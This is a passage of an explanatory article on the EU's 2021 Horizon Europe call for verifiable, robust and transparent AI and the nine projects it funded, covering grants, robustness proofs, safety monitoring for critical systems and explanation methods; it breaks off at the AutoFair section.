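# Horizon Europe research calls on verifiable, robust and transparent AI

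## The 2021 call and the nine projects it funded

In 2021 the European Commission invited proposals for research on AI systems whose reliability someone could check, whose outputs users could understand and which used less energy. The call, *Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI*, had a budget of €36 million and was part of Horizon Europe, the European Union's research and innovation programme for 2021 to 2027. Thirty-eight consortia applied by the deadline of 21 October 2021, and the Commission funded nine: AutoFair, ENEXA, EVENFLOW, REXASI-PRO, SAFEXPLAIN, SustainML, TALON, TUPLES and ULTIMATE. The projects were planned to run for about three years from late 2022, and their subjects included cancer forecasting, waste collection and self-driving wheelchairs.

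### The programme and its vocabulary

Horizon Europe began with a budget of about €95.5 billion. Its Cluster 4, "Digital, Industry and Space", funds research in those areas. The Commission spends most of the money through calls for proposals, which it divides into numbered topics. Each topic has its own text, budget and ranking, so a proposal competes only with others on the same topic. The 2021 topic was HORIZON-CL4-2021-HUMAN-01-01. The last two digits distinguish it from the 23 other topics in the HUMAN-01 call, which included virtual-reality haptics, disinformation and intellectual property.

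All nine grants are research and innovation actions (RIAs), which fund collaborative research by a consortium and can cover all eligible costs. EVENFLOW, for example, has a total cost of €3,431,000, all of it covered by the EU, according to Imperial College London's *Cluster 4*, a booklet of fact sheets from CORDIS (the Commission's public database of funded projects). The software company Netcompany-Intrasoft coordinates the project and shares €715,000 with its Luxembourg affiliate. The Greek research centre Demokritos receives €727,500, and four other partners receive between €470,000 and €527,500 each. Half a million euros over three years pays for perhaps two or three researchers, including overheads, so a project of this size consists of several small teams.

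For this topic, the Commission wanted results at technology readiness level (TRL) 4 to 5. The TRL scale measures a technology's maturity from 1 (basic principle observed) to 9 (proven in operation). At level 4 developers have validated the technology in a laboratory, and at level 5 in a relevant environment, such as a test track, so no project had to put anything into service.

The topic was also part of the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership, in which the Commission and an association of companies and research bodies agree on a research agenda that informs the calls. Every project had to set aside effort for joint work with the partnership, including cooperation with a companion topic worth €13 million. According to Ideal-ist, a network of national advisers on EU digital funding, the companion topic paid for running the partnership and linking related initiatives, among other things.

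### Trustworthy AI and the AI Act

"Trustworthy AI" has a fairly fixed meaning in EU usage. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission set out seven requirements, which Pozzi (2024) lists in slides on the TUPLES project:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
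- accountability

The list helps explain the topic's odd-looking title. It includes environmental well-being, so a project that only cuts electricity use can count as research on trustworthy AI, even though energy efficiency has little to do with whether a system's output is correct.

The other piece of policy background is the AI Act, which the Commission proposed on 21 April 2021, two months before the topic opened for applications on 22 June. The draft sorted AI systems by risk. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, would have to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, make the systems transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and complete a conformity assessment before selling them. The draft had little detail on how a developer could demonstrate any of this for a neural network, and left that largely to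 standards that did not yet exist.

The Commission encouraged applicants to propose standardisation methods "in support of the Commission regulatory framework". The call text doesn't mention the AI Act by name, but given the dates, the phrase almost certainly refers to it. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the act in 2024, about halfway through the projects, so the consortia had planned their work around a draft.

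### What the Commission asked for

Ideal-ist's *Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI* reproduces the full text of the topic. Applicants had to contribute to at least one of five expected outcomes: transparent, accountable and trustworthy AI; AI that meets industrial requirements such as accuracy, safety and repeatability; greener AI; AI spread across local devices and the cloud; and advances in complex systems and socially aware AI. They also had to place their proposal in one of five research areas, which follow the outcomes closely. In outline, from the Commission's own copy in CORDIS's *Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI*, the areas were:

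- New methods of learning, and symbolic or hybrid methods that join data-driven models to explicit knowledge. This area covers self-supervised, continual and federated learning (training on data that stays with its owners), as well as methods that give functional or performance guarantees.
- Advanced transparency, meaning explainability and other ways of improving users' understanding of how a system behaves.
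- Greener AI: lighter models, training that needs less data, and model designs suited to energy-efficient hardware.
- Edge AI, which runs close to the sensors on devices with little memory and computing power. Work on dividing tasks between such devices and the cloud was eligible; development of the hardware was not.
- Complex systems and socially aware AI, able to cope with network effects in large mixed communities of people and AI systems and to balance a user's wishes against the common good.

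Robustness is the first subject in the title but has no area of its own. It appears as one adjective in a long list under new methods of learning, and the phrase "verifiable robustness" is not used again after the title. The closest thing to a requirement is in the general scope, where the Commission asks for levels of technical performance, including accuracy and robustness, that are "guaranteed/verifiable and with corresponding confidence levels", without defining those terms.

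Researchers usually mean something quite specific by them. Take a classifier $f$ that reads a camera image $x$. The classifier is verifiably robust at $x$, within a distance $\varepsilon$, if someone can prove that

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon .$$

Ordinary testing counts the errors on some of the altered images $x'$, while a proof covers all those within the stated range. The mention of confidence levels also allows a weaker, statistical guarantee. A system might output a set of possible answers $C(x)$ and come with a proof that the set contains the true answer $y$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, for example 95%, provided that new data resemble the calibration data. The Commission's wording allowed a consortium to promise either kind of guarantee, or a looser one that amounts to careful measurement.

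Each project also had to demonstrate its scientific progress in real-world use cases and track it with indicators, demonstrators and benchmarks. Results had to be shared through the AI-on-demand platform, a public repository for European AI research. The Commission asked projects to consider ethics from the earliest stages of design, involve the social sciences and humanities where appropriate, and provide tools for testing, auditing and, where relevant, certification. It strongly encouraged research laboratories to team up with European companies that saw adopting AI "made in Europe" as key to their competitiveness.

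The call text sets no common benchmark or numerical threshold. Consortia chose their own indicators, which is understandable when one topic has to cover both railway safety and low-power chips. As a result, the projects' success rates are barely comparable, and a project could meet every condition of a topic headed "verifiable robustness" without proving that any system is robust.

The text also does not mention foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. Large language models are the best-known kind. The omission was less of an oversight in 2021 than it looks now, because researchers at Stanford University introduced the term in August 2021, when the topic was already open, and OpenAI released ChatGPT more than a year after the deadline. The Commission did list some of the techniques used to build foundation models, such as self-supervised and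 transfer learning, but only among many others. Under greener AI, it asked for lighter models that needed less data, while the leading companies were moving in roughly the opposite direction.

### The competition for grants

The Commission expected to divide the €36 million budget into nine grants of €4 million each. The topic had the largest budget and the most proposals of any in the HUMAN-01 call. Nine of the 38 proposals succeeded, or about 24%.

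Under Horizon Europe's standard rules, independent experts score each proposal from 0 to 5 on excellence, impact and quality of implementation. A proposal needs at least 3 on each criterion and 10 in total. The Commission then funds proposals in rank order until the money runs out. According to Ideal-ist, the wider call received 206 proposals, of which 4 were inadmissible, 9 were ineligible and 137 passed the quality threshold. Those 137 requested €673 million in total, but only €206 million was available. The Commission selected 46, or 24% of the eligible proposals, according to a table of success rates from Business Finland, the Finnish government's innovation agency. About two thirds of the proposals that passed the threshold therefore went unfunded. If the robustness topic resembled the rest of the call, about 25 of its 38 proposals passed the threshold and about 16 of those were not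 funded.

These odds were good by the programme's later standards. The 2024 successor topic drew 131 proposals, according to DevelopmentAid's *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)* (2024), and three won funding.

Applicants learned the outcome by late March 2022, five months after the deadline. The Commission signed AutoFair's grant agreement on 14 June, and the project's start date was 1 October, almost a year after the consortia wrote their plans.

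### The nine projects

EVENFLOW's *Meet the TrustWorthy AI Cluster* names all nine projects as "sibling projects" but gives only the code of the wider call, which doesn't identify their topic because the Commission retained 46 proposals under that call. The full topic code is on record for four of the nine. It appears in the CORDIS fact sheets for EVENFLOW and AutoFair, in ENEXA's *Efficient Explainable Learning on Knowledge Graphs*, and in DevelopmentAid's copy of REXASI-PRO's CORDIS entry, *REliable & eXplAinable Swarm Intelligence for People with Reduced mObility* (2022). AutoFair is the easiest project to assign to the wrong topic, since it works on fairness and the wider call had a separate €10 million topic on gender, race and other biases.

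The evidence for the other five projects is indirect but strong. EVENFLOW's list appears with the topic's five research areas, copied almost word for word, and it has as many projects as the Commission had planned grants.

The same page does not match projects to research areas, so the areas in the table below are inferred from each project's stated aims or, for TALON and ULTIMATE, from their full names alone. A dash means that the amount or coordinator is not established.

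| Project | Coordinator | EU contribution | Planned dates | Closest research area | Use cases or field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoFair | Czech Technical University in Prague | €3,350,720 | Oct 2022 – Sept 2025 | Transparency | Recruitment, advertising, banking |
| ENEXA | Paderborn University, Germany | €3,991,270 | Oct 2022 – Sept 2025 | Transparency | Machine learning on knowledge graphs |
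| EVENFLOW | Netcompany-Intrasoft, Belgium | €3,431,000 | Oct 2022 – Sept 2025 | Learning and hybrid methods | Cancer forecasting, factory robots, upkeep of infrastructure |
| REXASI-PRO | Partner in Trento, Italy | €3,551,158 | Oct 2022 – Sept 2025 | Learning and hybrid methods; also greener AI | Autonomous wheelchairs and flying robots |
| SAFEXPLAIN | Barcelona Supercomputing Center, Spain | – | Oct 2022 – Sept 2025 | Transparency | Cars, trains, satellites |
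| SustainML | – | – | Oct 2022 – Sept 2025 | Greener AI | Design of energy-efficient machine learning |
| TALON | – | – | About three years from late 2022 | Greener AI or edge AI | Automated industry |
| TUPLES | Partner in Toulouse, France | €3,798,285 (total budget) | Oct 2022 – Sept 2025 | Learning and hybrid methods; also transparency | Manufacturing, aircraft operations, sport management, waste collection, energy |
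| ULTIMATE | – | – | About three years from late 2022 | Learning and hybrid methods | Hybrid AI |

Most of the projects focus on hybrid methods and transparency. EVENFLOW combines neural networks with logical rules to forecast critical events, according to CORDIS's *Improving AI to forecast complex events*. TUPLES takes a similar approach to planning and scheduling. CORDIS's *Building trustworthy AI for planning and scheduling* says the project's consortium would evaluate the methods in a laboratory environment, which puts it at the lower end of the Commission's target. SAFEXPLAIN responds to a conflict between functional safety and deep learning, described in CORDIS's *Making AI explainable and traceable for critical autonomous systems*. Functional safety, the engineering discipline that keeps failures of electronic systems from causing harm, relies on deterministic software and pass/fail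 tests, whereas deep learning is statistical and depends on its training data.

None of the nine projects clearly fits the area of complex systems and socially aware AI. AutoFair comes closest, because that area's description includes non-discrimination, but its plan is mostly about certifying and explaining the fairness of individual AI systems. REXASI-PRO is the hardest to place because its plan touches at least three of the five areas. Its partners proposed to certify the robustness of wheelchairs and flying robots, explain their behaviour, secure their communications and lower their energy use.

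The five amounts in the table average about €3.6 million, somewhat below the €4 million the Commission had foreseen. Czech Technical University (2022) announced a grant of €3,840,846 for AutoFair in March 2022, about €490,000 more than the amount in the later CORDIS fact sheet. British participation probably explains the gap. Imperial College London joined AutoFair as an associated partner, funded by the British government instead of the EU, and €490,000 is close to what two other partners, the Athena research centre in Greece and the Technion in Israel, each received. Imperial has the same arrangement in EVENFLOW, where its EU contribution is zero.

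Seven of the projects had the same planned period, from 1 October 2022 to 30 September 2025. ENEXA appears to have kept to it, since its second reporting period in CORDIS's *Efficient Explainable Learning on Knowledge Graphs* ends on the planned final day. For the other six, the table gives the original planned dates, which don't include any extensions.

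## Guarantees of safety and robustness: SAFEXPLAIN, TUPLES and EVENFLOW

Three of the nine projects worked mainly on guarantees. EVENFLOW studied systems that combine neural networks with logical rules, and TUPLES studied software that plans long sequences of actions. Both produced mathematical proofs. SAFEXPLAIN aimed to put neural networks into cars, trains and satellites, and relied on development rules, monitoring and backup systems rather than proofs.

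### Proving that a decision will hold

A proof of robustness has to cover every input within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original one. A very small classifier shows what such a proof involves. Suppose it has two inputs, weights of 2 and −1 and no bias, so that its score is

$$s(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 ,$$

and it answers "yes" when the score is positive. At the input (1, 1) the score is 1. Now let each input shift by up to $\varepsilon$. In the worst case the first input falls and the second rises, which gives

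$$2(1-\varepsilon) - (1+\varepsilon) = 1 - 3\varepsilon .$$

The score stays positive for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/3, and that calculation is the certificate. The bound is exact, because at $\varepsilon = 1/3$ the input (2/3, 4/3) scores zero.

Here the signs of the weights give the worst case immediately. But a deep network passes its intermediate results through non-linear functions, so the change that lowers the score most differs from one region of inputs to another. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, and in practice the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so exact solvers often run out of time. Other tools use a relaxation, which computes a range that is certain to contain the true score but is usually too wide. The decision is robust if the bottom of this range is positive; otherwise the result is inconclusive.

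Statistical guarantees are a third option. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input to show that a decision is robust with high probability.

### EVENFLOW: networks joined to rules

EVENFLOW focused on complex event forecasting, which predicts critical situations from a stream of smaller events. Its partners built neurosymbolic systems, in which a neural network turns raw data into symbols and a logical component reasons about them. In a factory, for instance, a network might detect that one robot is slowing down and another is approaching, and a rule might combine the two events into a collision warning. A user can read the rule, which makes the forecast easier to explain.

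CORDIS's *Robust Learning and Reasoning for Complex Event Forecasting* covers the project's first 18 months, when most of the data for the use cases were artificial. The partners simulated the factory and infrastructure cases. For cancer, they trained a generative network on public molecular data, used it to create virtual patients and modelled how each patient's disease would progress.

Verifying such a system is harder than verifying a network alone, because a small change in the input can shift several symbols at once and the rules then combine the errors. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas et al., 2025) addresses this problem for EVENFLOW. Its running example is a self-driving car with a dashboard camera. One network detects whether there is a red light or a car in front, and another outputs an action, either braking or accelerating.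 The rule is that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front.

Suppose the networks give a probability of 0.6 to a red light, 0.8 to a car in front, 0.7 to braking and 0.3 to accelerating. The system obeys the rule if it brakes, or if it accelerates when neither obstacle is there, so the probability that it obeys is

$$0.7 + 0.3 \times (1-0.6) \times (1-0.8) = 0.724 .$$

The system counts as robust on that image if this number stays above 0.5 for every permitted change to the pixels.

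With $n$ symbols, finding the exact minimum can require $2^n$ evaluations, because each probability may be at either end of its range. Manginas and colleagues avoid this by compiling the rules into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications. They attach the circuit to the networks' outputs, which gives the whole system the form of one large network, and run an existing relaxation-based verifier on it. The verifier propagates ranges from the pixels to the final probability.

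The result is fast to compute but slightly pessimistic. If noise could move the probability of braking anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8 and raise the other two probabilities to 0.7 and 0.9, the true minimum would be 0.612. Simple interval arithmetic gives 0.606 because it does not account for the constraint that the probabilities of braking and accelerating must add up to one, and sets both to their lowest values.

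To measure the effect of the shortcut, the researchers used a standard task in which a system reads several handwritten digits and adds them up. They compared their method with a hybrid that relaxes only the network and solves the symbolic part exactly. For pixel changes of up to 0.001, both methods certified 90.6% of two-digit sums. For five-digit sums, the new method certified 76.7%, which is 1.6 percentage points less than the hybrid's 78.3%. Most of the drop between two and five digits comes from the added digits, since if each digit independently had a 95% chance of passing, about 77% of five-digit sums would pass.

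The hybrid could not verify any five-digit sums within 72 hours once the permitted change rose to 0.01. Marabou, a widely used exact verifier, took an average of 314 seconds per image to check the digit-reading network alone.

The driving experiment used real dashcam footage from 22 videos. The researchers selected 3,143 frames in which the vehicle obeyed the rule, trained two six-layer networks on 80% of them and tested on the rest. The networks were 97.2% and 96.3% accurate. Verification took about 0.09 seconds per frame.

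| Largest change to any pixel value | Test frames certified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the largest change in the table, 0.001, is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. The method certified nothing at that size, though this doesn't show that the networks are fragile there, because a relaxation can fail to certify a robust system. The experiment shows that verification can run quickly on networks and images of this size, but the changes it certified are so small that they offer almost no assurance against rain, glare or a dirty lens.

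The rule also leaves a gap because it compares the two networks' outputs only with each other, not with the actual road. If the detector misses a red light and the other network accelerates, the system still satisfies the rule.

Manginas and colleagues expect that certified training, which makes a network easier to verify, would substantially increase the changes they can cover. CORDIS lists a 2024 paper by De Palma and colleagues on training losses for verified robustness among EVENFLOW's publications, but Manginas and colleagues used only standard training for their driving networks. They also verify single images, whereas EVENFLOW's forecasters process data streams. Imperial College London developed an open-source verification toolkit for these forecasters, which AI-on-Demand Platform's *EVENFLOW tools designed to support your work* (2025) recommends for uses such as predictive maintenance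 and fraud detection.

### TUPLES: plans and policies

A certificate for one image guarantees little about a system that acts repeatedly, because each action changes the situation the system faces next. Many of the systems in TUPLES use a policy, a learned function that maps the current state to an action. A policy can be robust in every state and still steer an aircraft to a place it has too little fuel to leave. Checking every run is also infeasible. If chance events have five possible outcomes at each of 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion possible runs from a single starting point.

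One response is to search for failures by fuzzing, in which a program generates many unusual states and runs the policy from each of them. Some states lead to failure whatever the policy does, so testers also need an oracle, a procedure that determines whether the policy is at fault. One kind of oracle compares two states, one of which is clearly easier, for instance because the aircraft has more fuel. If the policy succeeds from the harder state but fails from the easier one, the policy is at fault. Such testing finds bugs but can't show that none remain.

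For proofs, the TUPLES researchers used predicate abstraction. They replaced the exact state with a few yes-or-no facts, such as "fuel is above the reserve", so that millions of states collapse into a handful of groups. The verifier then works out which groups the policy can move between:

1. If no path leads from the starting groups to an unsafe one, the policy is safe, because the abstraction includes every real run.
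2. If there is such a path, the verifier tries to reproduce it in the full model. Success means that it has found a real failure.
3. If the path turns out to be an artefact of the grouping, the verifier adds another fact that splits the offending group, and starts again.

CORDIS's *Trustworthy Planning and Scheduling with Learning and Explanations* lists the two papers behind this work: Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) on neural networks, and Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) on tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. *VESPA*, a paper on safe reinforcement learning, cited both in late 2026. According to the project's final report on CORDIS, its two algorithms sped up verification by two to five orders of magnitude, and verifying tree ensembles could be more than a thousand times faster than verifying neural networks. This is probably because a tree's decisions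 are simple threshold tests, such as "fuel below 300", which a solver handles far more easily than the layers of a neural network.

The speed also made it practical to repair policies. The partners built a loop that finds unsafe runs, corrects the tree ensemble's actions in them and verifies the result. The loop substantially reduced unsafe behaviour and led to full verification in several test domains.

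In other TUPLES systems, a symbolic planner makes the decisions and learning only helps it. The planner has an explicit model of what each action requires and changes, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A learned heuristic guides the search by estimating how far each state is from the goal. A bad estimate wastes time but can't produce an invalid plan, because the planner still checks every step against its model. Planners using the project's heuristics solved 160% more problems than those using earlier learned heuristics. The project's researchers also used machine learning to choose which questions to ask an expert when building a model, which reduced the number of questions needed by up to 72%.

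TUPLES combines its methods on a logistics problem involving the Beluga, an Airbus cargo plane that carries large aircraft parts between factories. Parts arrive by air, ground staff store them on racks, and the assembly line needs them in a certain order. A planner using learned heuristics, or a learned policy, proposes the moves. Some of the early policies were unsafe, and the repair loop made them provably safe. The project's faster planners, which may miss a solution that exists, matched the winners of a public competition that TUPLES organised on the same problem.

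An operator who dislikes the plan can question it through IPEXCO, an interactive planning platform with a chat interface based on a large language model. IPEXCO explains plans through conflicts, which are sets of goals that no plan can satisfy together. For example, an operator might learn that unloading the next flight on time conflicts with keeping a particular rack free, and could then drop one of these goals and ask for a new plan. The language model is a weak point because it may misinterpret the operator's question, and a proof about the plan doesn't rule out that error.

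The other use cases took different parts of the toolkit:

- For flight diversion, the partners combined reinforcement learning with A*, a classical search algorithm, to compute new routes. Explanations show the conflicts between fuel, time, cost and safety.
- For waste collection, the software company Optit got a route planner that works at the scale of a city. A user can remove part of a solution, let the planner rebuild it and ask why it chose one route over another.
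- For energy, also with Optit, the planner decides which generating units to run when demand is uncertain. One of the project's methods matched the quality of planning over many explicit scenarios and was about a hundred times faster.
- For football, the data company SciSports has a squad-planning tool in an end-user environment. It uses tree ensembles, which the researchers compressed and verified.

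Every proof in TUPLES depends on a model that someone wrote, including the list of states that count as unsafe. A verified Beluga policy won't drive the modelled racks into a forbidden state, but it may still fail if a trailer breaks down and the model doesn't include breakdowns. One TUPLES network design offers guarantees on data unlike its training data, but only for properties that an engineer specified in advance. Most of the technologies reached TRL 4 (validation in a laboratory), and some demonstrators reached levels 5 to 7.

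### SAFEXPLAIN: safety without a proof of the network

SAFEXPLAIN started from the problem that nobody can fully model what a car's camera might see, and from the practices of industries that already have strict rules for software. Engineers in these industries follow the V-model, which HiPEAC, a European network of computing researchers, describes as a path from safety goals to safety requirements and then to the design of the system, software and hardware. Tests at each level check the product against the requirements. An inspector can trace a piece of code to the requirement it serves. In a neural network, however, no single weight corresponds to "detect pedestrians", and engineers control the network's behaviour only indirectly, through the data and the training.

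The SAFEXPLAIN consortium kept the V-model and extended it. Its *AI-FSM* (2024) is an annex that companies apply alongside their usual functional safety management. It adds steps for preparing training and validation data, training the network and operating it, so that an inspector has documents to examine at each stage.

The next step is to decide how much depends on the network. CORDIS's *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI*, on the first 18 months, distinguishes three levels: the network supplies additional safety information, it intervenes in the management of safety, or it performs the safety function itself. The partners designed safety architectures for these different levels. While the system runs, monitors look for several kinds of trouble:

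- The input may differ from the training data, as when a dog appears in front of a system that has only learned to recognise people.
- The input may look familiar, but the model may still be unreliable on it.
- The image may contain too little information, for instance because two objects overlap.

Redundancy adds another check. Safety-critical computers often run the same calculation two or three times and treat any difference in the bits as a fault. This works badly for object detection, because two slightly different boxes around a pedestrian can both be correct, and identical runs would repeat the same mistake. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024), by Martí Caro, Axel Brando and Jaume Abella, proposes software that alters the image before the runs and compares what the outputs mean. According to Barcelona Supercomputing Center's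 *Safexplain DIVRED*, the method tolerates model inaccuracies as well as random hardware faults.

The benefit of repeated runs depends on how often they fail together. If a detector misses one pedestrian in 100 and two runs err independently, both will miss one in 10,000. But runs of the same network share the same weights and the same gaps in training, so both could miss up to one in 100. Using several different networks should reduce the overlap. In *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, Aldomà, Brando and colleagues designed such an ensemble, with an optional last stage that can reject a prediction. Rejecting a prediction is safe only if the machine has a fallback, which is easier to provide for a train that can stop than for a car on a motorway.

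A correct command can also arrive too late, so the consortium analysed its target computer, an NVIDIA Orin, to make running times more predictable. It published statistical methods for estimating how long a program might take in rare, slow cases.

The project combined all of this in a small demonstration system, the Core Demo, with versions for the three industries. The car version supports assisted braking, and the rail version looks for anomalies in signalling or onboard equipment, according to insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025). HiPEAC's *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems* (2025) calls the three cases "toy examples". The partners planned full demonstrators for September 2025. That month, exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025) published the scenarios the consortium had defined for its systems.

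The space case is the best documented. As a spacecraft approaches a satellite to dock with it, a network estimates the satellite's position and orientation from greyscale images, which are often low-resolution and vary widely in lighting and background. The design combines redundancy, diagnostics and supervision, and the network influences the manoeuvre but does not control it alone. In a live demonstration, the engineers added sensor noise, delayed some frames and tampered with the model. The diagnostics detected every fault, according to *SAFEXPLAIN*, an account by AIKO, the Italian company that led the case, while a safety module kept checking whether docking was still feasible. The demonstration is useful evidence that the parts work together on realistic hardware, but the engineers chose the faults themselves, and it was far too short to estimate how often the monitors would miss a fault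 in orbit.

Outside assessment has been limited. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center described a plan for two reviews, one by certification experts at exida, a consortium member, and one by independent experts under contract. CORDIS reports that by March 2024 the development lifecycle had received a positive assessment from "relevant entities in the domain", which it doesn't name. Such an assessment approves a procedure, but it doesn't certify a braking system or estimate how often a network developed under that procedure will be wrong.

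Standards have since changed, at least for cars. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, now audits carmakers and suppliers under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, because older safety standards don't fully cover AI. The audits also cover how a company manages safety, so they are closer to SAFEXPLAIN's lifecycle than to the proofs of EVENFLOW and TUPLES.

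## Explanation, fairness and energy use: the other six projects

Proofs played a smaller part in the other six projects. ENEXA and ULTIMATE worked on explanation, AutoFair on fairness, REXASI-PRO on wheelchairs and drones, and SustainML and TALON on energy use. ENEXA's results are the best documented and include a test with users. CORDIS's first reports on AutoFair, ULTIMATE, SustainML and TALON cover only the period up to March 2024, halfway through the projects, and contain few measurements.

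### ENEXA: explaining where a system fails

ENEXA worked on knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples, each made up of two entities and the relation between them, such as "Jakarta is the capital of Indonesia". A program that learns from a knowledge graph can express what it has learned in the graph's terms, which people can usually read. But real graphs are often large, incomplete and inconsistent, and standard reasoning software stops when it meets a contradiction, according to ENEXA's second report.

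One method from the project, PruneCEL, explains benchmark results. Zhang, Röder and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Benchmarking through the Lense of Concept Learning*, applied it to programs that answer questions from a knowledge graph. A benchmark typically reduces such a program's performance to a score, which doesn't show developers what kinds of question it gets wrong. The method has four steps:

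1. The researchers build a knowledge base about the test questions. For "On which island is the Indonesian capital located?", it includes the question word, the grammatical structure, the type of answer and facts about the places involved.
2. They sort the questions by whether the program answered them correctly.
3. PruneCEL searches for a logical description that covers the correctly answered questions and excludes the others. For a program that is good at geography, it might find $\exists\,\text{hasIriAnswer}.\text{Place}$, which covers every question with a place as an answer.
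4. A language model (ChatGPT in the experiments) turns the description into plain English.

The search starts from a description that covers every question and makes it more specific step by step. Many algorithms generate all possible refinements, including ones that fit none of the test questions. PruneCEL first queries the knowledge base for terms that fit at least one question and ignores the rest, which makes it fast enough for knowledge bases of 73 to 156 million triples. Unlike some slower algorithms, it is not guaranteed to find a perfect description when one exists, even with unlimited time. DICE's *ENEXA*, a page by the Paderborn research group behind the project, describes a plan to keep formal guarantees of completeness while scaling up, but PruneCEL gives up that guarantee for speed.

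Zhang and colleagues first tested the descriptions with an automatic measure, the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the questions covered by the description that the program answered correctly, and $R$ is the share of the program's correct answers that the description covers. The program MST5 answered 28 of 133 questions correctly on one test, so the useless description "every question" has a $P$ of 0.21, an $R$ of 1 and an F1 score of 0.35. The researchers compared PruneCEL with four other algorithms on seven sets of results.

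| Question set | Program explained | Correct answers | F1, best rival | F1, PruneCEL | Length of PruneCEL's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QALD-9 Plus (DBpedia) | gAnswer | 18 of 133 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 19 |
| QALD-9 Plus (DBpedia) | MST5 | 28 of 133 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 24 |
| QALD-9 Plus (DBpedia) | TeBaQA | 22 of 133 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 23 |
| QALD-9 Plus (Wikidata) | DeepPavlov | 26 of 116 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 107 |
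| QALD-9 Plus (Wikidata) | MST5 | 35 of 116 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 28 |
| QALD-10 | DeepPavlov | 61 of 394 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 10 |
| QALD-10 | MST5 | 121 of 394 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 20 |

PruneCEL won every comparison, but the competition was weak. Two of the four competing methods needed more than the ten-minute limit for their first step and often did no better than "every question", and the other two returned nothing. PruneCEL's best score also came with its worst explanation, a 107-symbol description covering DeepPavlov's 26 correct answers, which is closer to a list of the questions than to an account of what they have in common. Zhang and colleagues don't describe separate test questions, so some of the higher scores may reflect this kind of memorisation.

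They then ran a survey, which 41 people answered at least in part. The researchers recruited computer scientists, for example through mailing lists, and gave them two explanations of MST5 in English, 20 questions and some facts about each question. The participants had to judge whether the program could answer each question. The majority judged correctly on 16 of the 20.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can accurately predict a system's behaviour from the explanations, which seems too strong. They only used questions on which the description was right, so the survey tested only whether people could apply an explanation. The two descriptions have F1 scores of 0.56 and 0.57, so a reader who applied them perfectly would still often be wrong about MST5. A majority vote can also overstate individual accuracy. If each of 41 people were independently right 60% of the time, the majority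 would be right on about 90% of questions.

Some of the mistakes came from the translation into English, which can make a logically correct explanation misleading. ChatGPT translated the property "manifestation of" as "something that has a type or form", and participants then overlooked the relevant facts. It also translated "not an agent" as "not a person", although the knowledge base defined "agent" differently.

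ENEXA's other results include Tentris, a graph database that the project describes as up to 1,000 times faster than the state of the art on large datasets such as Wikidata. The report doesn't name the rival database or give a typical speed-up. The partners also built a reasoner that finds and reduces contradictions in graphs of more than a billion triples, and an explainer that builds explanations in conversation with the user. They planned to deploy their approach in business services, geospatial intelligence and brand marketing, but the report has no measurements from users in those sectors.

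### ULTIMATE: learned models with physics and rules

ULTIMATE's partners developed three kinds of hybrid AI, according to CORDIS's *mUlti-Level Trustworthiness to IMprove the Adoption of hybrid arTificial intelligencE*. A physics-informed model detects and classifies anomalies on satellites to reduce ground staff's workload. A neurosymbolic system reasons about safety where people and robots share a space. The third combines deep learning with Markov decision processes, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, to coordinate robots that sort and fetch objects in a logistics chain.

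A reaction wheel shows how physics can help to detect anomalies. Many satellites turn by speeding up or slowing down such a wheel. In a simple model with moment of inertia $J$, motor torque $\tau$ and friction coefficient $b$, the wheel's speed $\omega$ follows

$$J\,\frac{d\omega}{dt} = \tau - b\,\omega .$$

A monitor built on this model would work in three steps:

1. It calculates the speed that the wheel should have, given the commands to the motor.
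2. It subtracts this from the measured speed. For a healthy wheel, the difference stays close to zero.
3. A learned classifier sorts the differences by their pattern. A worn bearing adds friction, so the wheel lags behind more and more, while a faulty sensor might produce sudden jumps.

The classifier doesn't have to learn mechanics from data, so it should need fewer examples of faults, which are rare in orbit. An engineer can also understand a warning that the wheel is turning more slowly than its motor should drive it. CORDIS lists a 2024 paper by Penacho Riveiros and colleagues on detecting and categorising reaction-wheel anomalies in real time. Another, by Longuet and colleagues, covers formal verification of a classifier for a space application, so ULTIMATE did some work on proofs too.

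CORDIS's *Trustworthy AI for industries* lists a 30% reduction in downtime and lower operating costs as the project's targets. By March 2024 the partners had chosen performance indicators for each use case and implemented first versions of the models, but had "not yet evaluated" them, so the report has no result to compare with the 30% target.

The partners worked on automatic measures for the explanations. One of their papers, by Pawlicki (2023), is about explanation stability, which usually means that similar inputs should receive similar explanations. Stability is easy to test because software can calculate it without asking anyone. But an explainer that gave the same explanation for every input would be perfectly stable, so the measure can't replace a test with the engineers or factory workers who have to act on the explanations. The robotics demonstrator tracks workers precisely, so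 the project gave an ethics adviser the job of protecting their privacy and making sure that they were free to refuse to take part.

### AutoFair: choosing a fairness condition

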